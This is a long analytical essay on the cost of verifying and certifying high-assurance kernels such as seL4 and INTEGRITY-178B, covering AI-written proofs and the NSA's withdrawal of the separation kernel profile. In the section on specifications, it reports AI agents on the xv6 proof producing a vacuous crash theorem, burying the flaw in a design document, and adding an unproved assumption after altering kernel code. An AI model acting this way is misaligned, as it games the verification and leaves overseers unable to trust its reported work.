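In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), microkerneldude, a member of the seL4 team, put the cost of designing, writing and verifying the kernel at less than $400 a line, or at most $3.5 million in total. That excludes the one-off investment in tools and proof libraries. Pistachio, a similar research kernel with no assurance, cost between a third and half as much.

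According to the same post, verification effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size. If that held for a program as large as LOCK's TCB, an seL4-style proof of it would have taken more than 170 times as much work as seL4's. This growth is a strong reason to keep kernels small, and it also makes the cost of verifying seL4 a poor guide to the cost of verifying a full operating system.

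Spending on the proofs also continued after 2009. By the time Klein and colleagues wrote, the proofs and specifications had grown from about 200,000 lines to 480,000, as the kernel changed and the team proved more about it. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends these proofs, finished the correctness proof for 64-bit Arm processors in 2024, the integrity proof in 2025 and the confidentiality proof in August 2026. In June 2026, after years of work, it completed the first correctness proof for a version of seL4 that supports real-time programs of differing importance. That proof is for RISC-V, an open processor design, and still has to be ported to Arm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the 64-bit Arm proofs, and the US defense research agency DARPA is funding the port, so governments still pay for a good deal of the evidence.

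### The $1,000-a-line rule

Trustworthy Systems compares seL4 with an "industry rule of thumb" that certification at EAL6 costs $1,000 per line of code. At that rate, certifying a kernel of seL4's size would cost $8.7 million. Its page gives no source for the rule.

The figure of $1,000 a line probably comes from Green Hills Software, which makes the INTEGRITY-178B separation kernel. microkerneldude recalls that around 2006 Green Hills estimated the full cost of its high-assurance kernel at about that much, including design, implementation, validation, evaluation and certification. Trustworthy Systems uses the same figure for certification alone. The difference is large for a vendor that already has a working kernel, because if the figure covers all the work, the vendor has already paid part of the $8.7 million.

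The rule seems to rest on one vendor's rounded estimate for one product, as published by a rival project. The seL4 developers had some interest in a high figure, since it makes their own method look cheap. Their comparison is also uneven, because the $1,000 includes evaluation and certification and the $400 doesn't. Some of the apparent saving may just be work that seL4 had not yet gone through.

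A fixed price per line is doubtful if effort grows with the square of the code's size. LOCK's $23 million works out to about $200 per line of TCB code, unadjusted for inflation, and also covered an encryption unit and a Unix layer. LOCK had no code-level proof and no completed evaluation, which probably explains much of the gap between $200 and $1,000 per line. The $1,000 figure is usable as an order of magnitude for a small kernel, but budgeting with it would be a mistake.

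### Spreading the cost over sales

Evidence is a fixed cost, because a proof costs the same whether the vendor sells ten copies or ten million. The following figures are purely illustrative. They divide the $8.7 million from the rule of thumb, and the $3.5 million implied by seL4's upper limit, by different numbers of sales:

| Units sold | Cost per unit at $8.7 million | Cost per unit at $3.5 million |
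|---|---|---|
| 30 | $290,000 | about $117,000 |
| 1,000 | $8,700 | $3,500 |
| 1,000,000 | $8.70 | $3.50 |

Going from the higher cost to the lower one cuts the cost per unit by 60 percent, while going from 1,000 units to a million cuts it by 99.9 percent. Upkeep adds to the disadvantage of small volumes. If keeping the evidence current cost 20 percent of the original sum each year (another invented figure), ten years of upkeep would triple the total, adding $17,400 per unit at 1,000 units and $17.40 at a million.

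Cost is therefore a weak explanation on its own. A company that expected to sell a million copies could easily afford this evidence, so if it declined to produce it, it must have doubted that it would sell that many or that customers would care about the evidence. For a company expecting a few dozen military sales, the same cost could determine whether it built the product.

Besides money, formal assurance required people who were hard to find. Smith says that productive members of a formal assurance team generally had graduate degrees and an unusual aptitude for mathematics, and that experienced team leaders were very rare. Even a rich vendor would have struggled to hire several such teams at once.

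### AI-written proofs

By late 2026 AI had sharply reduced the labour needed to write proofs about system software. Nobody has to trust the AI, because its proofs can be run through a proof checker such as Rocq or Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically.

Early in the year, the results on seL4 itself were still modest. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that can run on local hardware and gave it 660 theorems from the seL4 project, along with relevant definitions and earlier results. It proved 52 percent of the theorems. The previous best was 27 percent, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 seL4 theorems. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), language models failed on a representative seL4 theorem even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker. In all of these tests, the models had to fill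 gaps in a structure that people had already designed.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified a whole kernel. The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. AI agents wrote nearly all of the proof in 102 days, including the time to build the verification framework. The proof applies to the compiled kernel, so a compiler bug can't invalidate it. It also covers boot code, concurrent processor cores, and devices that write directly to memory. Klein and colleagues had to assume that seL4's boot code and hand-written assembly were correct.

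The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about 45 cents per line of code, and the rented cloud machines cost extra. That figure excludes the labour of the two authors, operating-systems experts who typed 6,058 prompts. Even if both had worked all 102 days, their labour would total less than one person-year, compared with about 20 for seL4's original proof. At a hypothetical $300,000 per person-year, their work would bring the total to roughly $45 a line. seL4's $400 a line also covers designing and writing the kernel, whereas xv6 already existed, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.

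Maintaining the proofs also took less work. Every change to xv6's source moves addresses in the compiled program and breaks proofs across the project. The proofs went through 26 updates for new versions of the source. Among the updates that could be timed, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and the slowest took about 12 hours. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes how people supervised agents more closely while repairing the proofs for a garbage collector (software that reclaims unused memory) after a change made an old assumption false.

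But the xv6 proof by Kaashoek and Zeldovich does not establish non-interference, the property that customers buy a separation kernel for. Non-interference means that one program cannot leak data to another or observe its information. The seL4 team found that proving it took relatively little work once they had the correctness proof, though seL4's design gives programs few ways to affect each other. Programs on xv6 share a file system and a pool of process numbers, so full non-interference may be false there.

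Other projects from 2026 suggest that xv6 was no fluke:

- Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports directing AI agents for five weeks, on consumer subscriptions, to produce machine-checked work from application code down to a RISC-V processor. He argues that verification now raises productivity, because the proof checker lets one person safely direct many agents.
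- Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The guarantee is that the code won't crash, for 239 specific entry points and inputs under 64 MB, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).
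- Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*).

The length of a proof no longer seems to be much of an obstacle. The xv6 project has about 240 lines of proof material for each line of kernel code, ten times seL4's original ratio. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days for the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. That is evidence of the capacity to write long proofs and little more, because mathematicians already agreed on the theorem's exact statement, while a kernel's developers have to work out what to prove.

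### Specifications, hardware and evaluators

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get cheaper, choosing the right specification, model and assumptions becomes the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification services, so this conclusion suits them, but both LOCK and xv6 support it.

Like the ACCAT Guard before it, the Standard Mail Guard had to bypass its own kernel's multilevel security to function. Its first formal analysis showed that the system enforced multilevel security correctly except where privileged software bypassed it, but did not address whether the guard released the right messages. Smith says the proofs became relevant only in later releases, when the team extended the policy to describe how the guard should behave.

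On xv6, the AI agents produced a theorem that files would survive a crash, but it assumed that every reboot began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about crashes. The agents had recorded the problem in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read it in full and learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the projects were finished. They also found the agents poor at inventing useful abstractions. In one case, an agent altered the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it had not recognised.

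A proof about a kernel also depends on a description of the hardware, and that description can be wrong. The xv6 proof uses the official formal model of RISC-V processors, which contained a bug. In the model, one core could restore a memory mapping that another core had just removed, and on a separation kernel this might give a partition access to memory it had lost. A set of 77 tests compared the proof's model of the complete computer with two simulated systems and a real circuit board, and revealed 35 discrepancies. Most commercial servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a complete x86 program running as a Linux process, which still falls far short of a proof about a kernel.

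The assumptions behind a proof can also make a verified product awkward to use. Until 2026, seL4's proof of information flow control held only if developers set each partition's share of processor time in advance and never changed it while the system ran. Proofcraft says this made information flow control hard to apply in practice. Its new version lets a system switch between several schedules, so virtual machines can have longer turns while they start up.

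Evaluators still have to accept the result, though machine checking reduces how much they must read. To understand the statement of the main xv6 theorem, a reviewer must read about 4,600 lines of the authors' definitions and 21,000 lines of the processor model, out of 1.6 million lines in the project. But an A1 or Common Criteria evaluator also judges the design documents, the testing and the vendor's interpretation of the requirements, which a proof checker can't do for them. Secure Computing had already finished LOCK's proofs when it decided it could not afford the evaluation.

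## How long evaluation takes and how fast its result ages

Green Hills Software took the risk that Secure Computing had avoided with LOCK when it put its separation kernel, INTEGRITY-178B, through a complete high-assurance evaluation. The evaluation took about 41 months, and the certificate, issued in September 2008, covered one release of the kernel on one circuit board. Its value therefore depended on how long customers would want that combination and how much of the evaluation evidence would still apply if either the kernel or the board changed.

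### What a certificate covers

Common Criteria evaluators examine a "target of evaluation", which is one version of a product in one configuration. The target can include hardware, since a kernel relies on the processor to protect memory. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), the target consisted of software release IN-ICR750-0101-GH01_Rel, one model of Compact PCI card and the PowerPC 750CXe processor on that card. (NIAP, the National Information Assurance Partnership, is the US certification body. The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology set it up together.)

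The target left out things that most customers need, including device drivers. Customers could run drivers inside partitions, but the evaluation excluded any driver that needed the processor's privileged mode. The kernel could slow its remaining covert channels to any chosen rate, with some loss of performance, but the customer guide did not explain how to calculate the settings. A customer who needed a guaranteed limit had to do more analysis, and Green Hills offered help with that under a separate contract.

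Even the grade was disputed. NIAP's certificate gives the level as "EAL6+, High Robustness", but its report says the product does not technically satisfy any EAL, because the NSA's Separation Kernel Protection Profile (SKPP) mixes standard requirements with many of its own. In 2009 a marketing executive at Wind River, a rival vendor, said that Green Hills had certified only to "high robustness", not EAL6+. Green Hills Software (2009) demanded a retraction and argued that the profile was harder to meet than EAL7.

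### Forty-one months

Green Hills Software (2005) announced on 19 April 2005 that it had hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a commercial testing laboratory, and that the evaluation would begin immediately. The evaluation had a head start because SAIC could reuse documents that Green Hills had written for flight safety certification, and the avionics company Rockwell Collins was producing the formal model and proofs under an Air Force contract. The F-35 and F-22 fighter programmes and a military drone programme supplied part of the money.

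NIAP accepted the evaluation plan on 12 August 2005 (Green Hills Software, 2005), before the requirements were finished. In *An interview with Green Hills Software’s CTO David Kleidermacher* (Schnakenburg, 2009), Kleidermacher explained that the protection profile, which set those requirements, had to pass its own certification first. Its final version is dated 29 June 2007, about 26 months after the evaluation began. SAIC also had to invent methods for checking requirements that no existing guidance covered, and NIAP's validators had to approve the methods.

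SAIC finished its evaluation in April 2008. The NSA then attacked the kernel with its own and standard tools, and concluded in August that it could resist a highly capable attacker. NIAP's report followed on 1 September. Green Hills said the process had cost millions of dollars (McHale, 2008, *Green Hills Software obtains EAL6+ operating system security certification*). Kleidermacher gave Schnakenburg a similar figure and said the government had paid at least part of it.

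A second vendor might have been quicker, since it would have started with a finished profile and tested methods. But its product might have been less suited to evaluation. INTEGRITY had been on the market since 1997, and according to Kleidermacher its designers had planned for formal evaluation from the beginning. A vendor with a new kernel and no flight safety documents would have had more work to do, and perhaps no Air Force contract to pay for the proofs.

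According to Green Hills, a competitor that was quarreling with Wind River at the time, Wind River promised EAL7 certification for one kernel in 2002 and again in 2004, switched the promise to a second product in 2006 and to a third in 2008, and had no certificate for any of them by late 2009. Green Hills doesn't explain why Wind River cancelled the earlier plans. If the dates are right, Wind River was replacing its products about as fast as Green Hills could get one product evaluated.

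### What a change does to the evidence

High-assurance evidence connects the security policy to a formal model, the model to the design, the design to the code, and the code to the processor that runs it. A later change can break any of these connections, so someone has to show again that they hold.

| Change | Evidence to check again |
|---|---|
| Patch to the kernel | Match between design and code, test results, sometimes the proof |
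| New compiler | Test results, because the same source now produces different instructions |
| New processor or board | Start-up code, memory protection, device handling, covert channel analysis |
| New configuration setting | Whatever analysis assumed the old setting |

Green Hills had automated all of its tests, so it could rerun them on a recompiled kernel with little effort. Covert channel analysis is harder to repeat because it depends on details of timing and shared hardware that differ between processors.

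Deeper evaluation makes the result age faster. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the international rules on changes to certified products, gives the example of a product certified at EAL1. Its developer can change the source code without affecting the assurance documents, because they don't cover source code. A kernel certified at EAL6 or above has evidence about every layer, so almost any change affects some of it.

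Under these rules, the vendor writes an analysis of what a change affects, and the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. A minor change qualifies for "maintenance", which extends the existing certificate to the new version, usually without fresh testing by independent evaluators. A major change requires re-evaluation, although evaluators can reuse earlier results that still apply. There is no fixed method for telling the two apart. A bug fix can be either, and several minor changes can add up to a major one, so a vendor with an urgent patch may not know in advance how long approval will take.

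The Orange Book's evaluators had the same problem. Schaefer recalls that by the time a product had its rating, the version on sale was several maintenance releases ahead. During his time at the center, the staff never agreed on how to apply its Ratings Maintenance Program at B2 and above. Vendors at those levels, who had the most detailed evidence, therefore had no agreed way to update it without a complete re-evaluation.

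Customers may also have to wait to patch a product. New Zealand's government security manual, from the intelligence agency GCSB, forbids agencies to patch high-assurance products until the GCSB has assessed the patch and specifically directed them to apply it. The rule makes sense because a patch could introduce a new flaw into a carefully examined product, but agencies have to keep running software with a known flaw while they wait.

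INTEGRITY-178B also provides the best evidence that changes can be approved quickly. The F-35 programme had helped pay for the evaluation, but the 2008 certificate did not cover the PowerPC 7448 processor used in the aircraft's main cockpit display. Green Hills submitted its analysis on 9 July 2009. According to CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2009), the US scheme approved the new version 22 days later. Although the change involved new functions and new hardware, the scheme classed it as minor because it did not affect the flow of information between partitions.

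Kleidermacher had predicted this, telling Schnakenburg that the first certification was "about 99 percent of the work" and that moving to another platform would mean re-evaluating device drivers while reusing the formal methods. The 22 days exclude the time Green Hills spent preparing the analysis on which the approval largely rested, but a new processor did not require another 41 months.

It is less clear how often this happened. In November 2009 Green Hills Software listed four more certifications on other PowerPC processors, all from September and October of that year. *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, the public entry in the sec-certs certificate database, shows only the July update. The others may have been approvals within particular military programmes.

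### The second certificate

NIAP certified INTEGRITY-178B again on 31 January 2011, 29 months after the first report. The board and processor were the same, but the software was now version 4.2. According to Green Hills Software (2011), the new version added more networking features, a file system and support for ARINC 653, an avionics standard for partitioned software. SAIC and the NSA both tested this version, so the changes evidently went well beyond maintenance. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) again applies only to the named version in its evaluated configuration.

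The evaluators had also changed their advice about the old board. In 2008 NIAP reported that the board's security did not depend on the PCI bus, except for power, or on other devices connected to the bus. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011) warns that customers might have to trust some of those devices because of how the PCI hardware worked.

The 2011 report also adds a warning about the processor's L2 cache, which stores recently used data to speed up memory access. Evaluators had tested the kernel with the cache off, partly to stop programs from using it as a covert channel. NIAP expected that some customers would want to turn it on for speed and cautioned that this could have serious consequences for security. Those customers would be running the certified software on the certified board in a configuration that nobody had evaluated.

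### The 2020 dispute

NIAP withdrew the SKPP in 2011. In 2020, two vendors argued in Aviation Today about the value of the old certificates. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, a German company that sells the competing kernel PikeOS, said that to his company's knowledge nobody had maintained an SKPP certificate since the withdrawal. He said any hardware or software vulnerability discovered since then therefore remained in the certified products. He added that SYSGO continually renewed its own certificates with Germany's federal cybersecurity office.

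Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills conceded that the point about uncorrected vulnerabilities was "technically correct" but called it irrelevant. CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, had no entries for INTEGRITY-178. He said Green Hills also based newer versions on the certified code and gave up-to-date evidence at the SKPP's level to each programme that needed the highest assurance.

The certification records seem to support Jastroch on maintenance. The 2008 certificate has a single update, from 2009, and expired in July 2012, while the sec-certs entry for the 2011 certificate appears to list no updates. But Green Hills had little choice, because when the NSA dropped the profile, it also said it would no longer support certification of operating systems in general. At least under the 2021 rules, a vendor can request maintenance only from the body that issued the original certificate,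 so Green Hills could not have had its certificates maintained in Germany, though it could have paid for a new evaluation there.

Maintenance would not have dealt with Jastroch's main worry anyway, because the CCDB states that it gives no assurance against vulnerabilities or attack methods discovered after the original certificate was issued. SYSGO's renewals may have done more, but Jaenicke claimed that no other operating system held a certificate at EAL6 or above. If that claim was right, buyers had to choose between an old certificate from a very deep examination and a current one from a shallower examination.

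The kernel's empty CVE record is weak evidence that it has no serious flaws, because few outsiders may have looked for them, or whoever found one may have kept quiet. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a buyer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the kernel has no serious flaw. If a proprietary kernel used mainly in aircraft has a 90 percent chance of an empty record even with a flaw, the empty record raises the buyer's confidence to only about 53 percent. For a product that thousands of researchers attack, the chance of an empty record despite a flaw might be 5 percent, and an empty record would then raise confidence to about 95 percent. A leak in the processor could also be missing from the kernel's CVE record, because researchers would probably report it under the processor's name.

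The NSA's tests in 2008 and 2011 are better evidence because experts attacked the software after Green Hills gave them its source code. The results apply to the versions the NSA tested and the attacks it knew about then. By 2020 Green Hills was also selling a multiprocessor version, INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, which neither certificate covered.

Jaenicke's claim about fresh evidence is more persuasive, at least for military customers, who had accepted LOCK on much the same basis. But the evidence stays within each programme, and a bank or hospital can't look it up. So assurance that vendors keep current in this way is available mainly to customers who already buy through defense programmes, which would help confine the products there.

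### Newer rules on expiry and patching

Common Criteria certificates used to have no general expiry date. Since June 2019 they have been valid for five years by default, according to *Certificate validity* (2021) from the CCDB, the board that sets the rules. The board calls this period administrative. It considers a certificate technically valid only on the day of issue, because nobody can predict how attacks will develop.

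A vendor can extend a certificate's validity through "re-assessment", in which a laboratory tests the unchanged product against current attacks. If the product passes and the vendor publishes the result, the certificate gains another five years. Under the 2021 edition of the continuity rules, maintenance is normally available for only two years after certification. National schemes such as Sweden's now follow a new edition from February 2024, as CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) explains.

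The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the European Union's own scheme. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists an amendment of 8 December 2025 that covers assurance continuity. According to the amendment's preamble, a certification body should withdraw the certificate of a product that fails re-assessment, and may issue another with a different scope. Under the more lenient 2021 international rules, a vendor could keep the certificate by publishing the poorer result.

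Recent measures may make patching easier, though they don't shorten the first evaluation. The EU scheme can cover patches that a vendor applies through a process evaluators have already assessed, according to Lexaris, and ISO/IEC (2023) published a patch management extension to the Common Criteria. The extension does not require evaluators to test the final product. Customers get fixes sooner but have to trust the vendor's procedures for the newest code, and those who pay for EAL6 or EAL7 usually want someone to have examined the code itself. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) gives examples of minor and major changes, which should make decisions more predictable.

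### Evaluation time and platform life

Certification pays when the platform stays fixed for much longer than the evaluation takes. If an evaluation takes time $T$ and the platform remains in use for time $L$, counted from the start of the evaluation, the certificate covers at most this share of the platform's life:

$$1 - \frac{T}{L}$$

The share is zero if the platform disappears before the evaluation ends, as it did for some Orange Book vendors.

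| Platform life | Share covered, 41-month evaluation | Share covered, 12-month evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0% | 67% |
| 5 years | 32% | 80% |
| 10 years | 66% | 90% |
| 30 years | 89% | 97% |

Faster evaluation would matter most for short-lived hardware, such as the accelerator chips that AI companies use. For a platform that lasts 30 years, cutting the evaluation from 41 months to 12 adds only eight percentage points to the share of the platform's life that remains after evaluation.

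The F-35 display's processor changed, but the certificate remained valid. Only what the evidence depends on has to stay fixed, so $L$ is better understood as the time between major changes. A vendor that keeps hardware-specific code small and separate can extend $L$ across several processors. Current rules still require re-assessment every five years, and a feature release like version 4.2 can count as a major change.

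This condition fits aircraft well, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Trains, power stations and medical equipment also keep the same computers for many years, and Green Hills named the rail, utility and medical industries as markets when it announced the second certificate. But every system it listed as using INTEGRITY-178B was an aircraft or spacecraft. Kleidermacher told Schnakenburg that many customers for the company's ordinary commercial version did not necessarily need a certified product and were content to know that theirs shared its kernel technology.

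## Why the NSA withdrew the separation kernel protection profile

INTEGRITY-178B earned both of its certificates under the Separation Kernel Protection Profile (SKPP), which the NSA issued in June 2007. The US scheme archived the profile on 1 September 2011, according to sec-certs, and Green Hills says no other operating system earned a certificate under it. If official backing kept vendors investing in high assurance, its loss might explain why separation kernels didn't reach other markets. Whether it does depends on why the NSA withdrew the profile and what vendors could have gained from it.

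### What the SKPP demanded

The NSA began planning the separation kernel protection profile (SKPP) in 2003. It assigned the writing to a small team from the Naval Postgraduate School and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, who started from an unpublished draft by members of The Open Group. In *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, team members Levin, Nguyen and colleagues explain that the work took four years mainly because so much of it was new. The SKPP was the first profile the US government approved for "high robustness" products, which are meant to withstand well-funded, sophisticated attackers.

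A kernel that follows the SKPP loads its security policy from configuration data when it starts. The data contains two tables. The partition table lists which partitions may read from or write to which others. A finer table does the same for each program and each resource, such as a block of memory, so that a program gets only the access it needs (security engineers call this least privilege). In the version that stood for two years of drafting, a flow needed permission from both:

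$$\text{allowed}(s, r, m) \iff (s, r, m) \in F \ \text{ and } \ (p(s), p(r), m) \in P$$

Here $s$ is a program, $r$ is a resource, and $m$ is the mode of access (read or write). $F$ is the finer table, $P$ is the partition table, and $p$ gives the partition of a program or resource.

Suppose one partition holds an encryption program and a fault logger, and the partition table lets that partition write to the network. Under the partition table alone, a compromised logger could send out unencrypted data. The finer table can give network access to the encryption program only.

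A designer could work out in advance which flows both tables allow and load only the result. Levin and colleagues advise against this because people have to check the policy. A hypothetical system with five partitions, 50 programs and 500 resources has 25 pairs of partitions but 25,000 pairs of programs and resources. If every flow needs permission from both tables, an accreditor can read the smaller partition table and know that the larger table can't allow any flow it forbids.

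That guarantee became optional in 2006. Some vendors wanted to enforce only one of the tables, and at one point the NSA directed the team to let the finer table override the partition table. Under the final rule, a vendor can enforce either or both. If a vendor enforces only the finer table, an explicit permission there overrides the partition table. Levin and colleagues call the final rule more complicated and less restrictive than the original. They suggest vendors could still use the original rule as the default.

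The SKPP also requires designers to identify the programs they trust. The naval office, for example, sends rough ship positions from a Secret partition through a filter to an unclassified one. If replies flow back, data can travel in a loop, and neither partition is strictly above the other. The designer has to pick a set of flows without loops as the basic policy, and any program that causes a flow outside that set must be trustworthy. Here the natural exception is the filter's output, so the filter needs evidence of correct behaviour and the two large operating systems don't.

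The Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive branch, issued the finished *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* in 2007. The profile requires a formal model of the policy, a covert channel analysis, evidence that the kernel starts up securely, and a plan for maintaining the rating. Its most unusual section, "platform assurance", requires the vendor to define the hardware platform, specify it, test that it conforms to the specification, test its security, and assess its vulnerabilities. For an ordinary operating system, evaluators can assume that the hardware works.

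### One Box, One Wire

US Central Command, which oversaw the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, wanted separation kernels for office PCs. According to UPI, many of its staff had two to five computers around their desks and used a switch box to move between networks. A project called One Box, One Wire was meant to replace this setup. US Central Command's *One Box* (2008) describes a design in which the INTEGRITY kernel runs on a single machine and hosts Top Secret, Secret and unclassified virtual machines.

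According to Heiser's *Formal Verification and seL4* (2023), the project planned to build on INTEGRITY's existing certification by moving the kernel to commodity desktop hardware. But the certificate covered one embedded circuit board, and a PC has a different processor, graphics hardware, USB devices and much else.

Green Hills wanted to sell to the same kind of user, and had formed a subsidiary to market the operating system to private companies as well as government agencies, according to Dark Reading's *Secure OS Gets Highest NSA Rating, Goes Commercial*. The Register (2008) pointed out that INTEGRITY ran on ordinary PC processors, but the version rated EAL6+ was an embedded one without a file system or shell. Before a company could buy a certified kernel for its PCs, someone would have to produce the evidence about PC hardware that the SKPP required.

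### The case against workstations

In March 2010 the NSA completed a study called *Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations*. Heiser summarises its conclusion: SKPP validation was infeasible on commodity hardware because of the hardware's complexity, and the profile therefore had limited relevance there. The NSA's withdrawal notice cites the study and says that supporting SKPP evaluations had revealed difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on complex commodity platforms. Read alongside the profile itself, the summary and the notice suggest this argument:

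1. A high-robustness certificate needs evidence about the hardware beneath the kernel.
2. Commodity workstations are too complex for anyone to produce that evidence.
3. Manufacturers also change them too quickly for the evidence to stay valid.
4. SKPP validation on commodity workstations is therefore infeasible.

The need for hardware evidence is hard to dispute, because a graphics card that can read memory without going through the processor's checks would break the separation enforced by even a flawless kernel. Even INTEGRITY's simple board needed warnings about its cache and PCI bus.

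The Naval Research Laboratory supported the NSA on complexity. In *Separation Virtual Machine Monitors*, McDermott, Montrose and colleagues agree that separation kernels are stronger than any alternative but that building them on modern commodity hardware is no longer justifiable. They blame "creep" in the hardware, as manufacturers keep adding features. For example, PC processors have a mode in which firmware runs outside the operating system's control. Kernel developers have to account for every such feature, even those their customers don't use.

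The laboratory had a reason to agree, because it was developing an alternative called Xenon, a cut-down version of the open-source Xen virtual machine monitor. Kirby, McDermott and Campbell (2017) say in *Commonality and Variability Analysis for Xenon Family of Separation Virtual Machine Monitors* that such software is too large for formal verification, because it has to support all the features of commodity hardware, but small enough for a complete semi-formal specification. For strict separation, Xenon can stop two virtual machines from running at the same time, which blocks some ways of leaking data but makes sharing a machine less convenient.

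The speed of hardware change is a weaker premise than complexity. A manufacturer might replace a PC model before a 41-month evaluation ended, but INTEGRITY's quick approval on the F-35's processor suggests that new hardware doesn't always require a full new evaluation. However, a new PC with different devices and firmware would have been less likely to qualify as a minor change.

The NSA's notice doesn't define scalability, but the term could plausibly refer to the number of possible machines. If a manufacturer offers three processors, four chipsets and five graphics cards, evaluators who have to examine complete machines face 60 combinations. They could examine the 12 parts separately if the hardware reliably confined each one, but on a PC many parts can affect the rest.

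The NSA takes part in US evaluations at EAL5 and above, according to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020). Evaluating each new platform would therefore have taken up the agency's specialists' time as well as the vendor's money.

Even if every premise is true, the argument rules out SKPP certificates only for workstations. The NSA could have kept the profile for simple hardware, so the agency needed another reason to withdraw it completely.

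### Certified kernels in uncertified systems

The NSA's other stated reason was that conformance to the SKPP did not, by itself, give enough confidence that a larger system containing the kernel would protect national security information. Aviation Today reports that the agency shifted from certifying operating systems to examining the evidence for a complete system in its operating environment.

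*Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway* (Weissman and Levin, 2011) gives some support for this. In the mid-2000s, Weissman and Levin surveyed a dozen security products in development, all of which appeared to meet the government's requirement for evaluation. Every product needed extra untrusted code to work where customers wanted to use it, so the complete system was uncertified. Levin had also led the SKPP paper quoted above, so he was not hostile to evaluating products.

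The NSA stopped certifying products against the SKPP, but in 2011 it still advised developers to consult the profile for design guidance and called separation kernels, together with least privilege, "sound design choices for security-critical systems".

That position is a little awkward because the evidence for a whole system has to include evidence about its kernel. If nobody certifies the kernel separately, each programme has to examine it again or accept the vendor's account. A certificate for one component can't establish whether the whole system is secure, but it can save a lot of repeated work.

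### Boards simple enough to certify

The workstation argument did not apply to the hardware that most separation kernels ran on. INTEGRITY's evaluation had succeeded on a simple embedded board, and the NSA knew that embedded developers wanted the technology. NSA's *IA Guidance Executive Summary*, from January 2009, describes "significant interest" in using evaluated separation kernels to handle several classification levels on one processor. The NSA gave detailed instructions for three of the four scenarios in the guidance, and told developers to redesign the system in the other because no reasonable guidance would protect it. The agency could have limited the SKPP in a similar way.

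INTEGRITY also received its second certificate in January 2011, ten months after the workstation study. In a December 2010 paper, Levin and colleagues were still explaining the requirements and correcting errors for "future SKPP users". Neither the certification nor the paper is evidence that the profile had become unworkable on embedded hardware.

The best argument against keeping a profile limited to simple boards is that embedded boards were becoming more like PCs. The 2009 guidance already had to address caches and devices that access memory directly, and vendors were moving to multicore processors. Some avionics specialists told Aviation Today that the SKPP could handle only comparatively simple embedded processors. Such a profile might therefore have covered less of the market each year. But in 2011 that market still included military aircraft, so withdrawing the profile looks hard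 to justify on technical grounds alone. The NSA may have had better uses for its evaluators.

### What vendors lost

For a vendor, the more serious objection to the withdrawal is that it removed the only official US reward for building a kernel to this standard. A new competitor could spend as much as Green Hills had and get no equivalent certificate, while Green Hills could keep citing its own. Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* still advertises the SKPP and EAL6+. The seL4 developers also had a problem, because US evaluators no longer certified operating systems even at EAL5. Heiser, one of the project's leaders, places seL4 above EAL7 since its proof covers the code, while EAL7 accepts informal evidence there.

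The 2011 withdrawal can't explain why high-assurance products had failed to spread before then. The A1 systems had official backing and still sold badly. INTEGRITY had a certificate for almost three years before the withdrawal, but private buyers who wanted it for PCs would have had to run it on hardware the certificate didn't cover. In 2011 those buyers lost the prospect of a suitable certificate, which the NSA's own study had already called infeasible.

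Military buyers could still have whole systems accredited. AFCEA, a US defense technology association, describes the Air Force Research Laboratory taking a Dell computer with INTEGRITY's kernel through certification and accreditation as a complete system, to replace three separate machines. As with LOCK, this route suited buyers with their own experts, which most businesses lack. The withdrawal probably reinforced these products' confinement to defense more than it caused it.

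### US evaluation since 2011

The US scheme now evaluates products against fairly narrow profiles, each for one type of technology. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) describes the process. A vendor hires one of nine commercial laboratories, and together they choose the profile and the features to test. The laboratory checks those features, searches public records for known vulnerabilities and tests for them. NIAP reviews the results and adds the product to a list. Agencies must choose commercial products for national security systems from that list.

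*Protection Profile for QQQQ*, a template for writing new profiles, requires "exact conformance", so vendors can't add requirements. It also specifies the evaluation activities that laboratories must carry out. This should solve much of the problem Schaefer described with the Orange Book, because vendors can see in advance what evaluators will ask for. But a vendor with a formal proof gets no credit for it if the profile doesn't require one.

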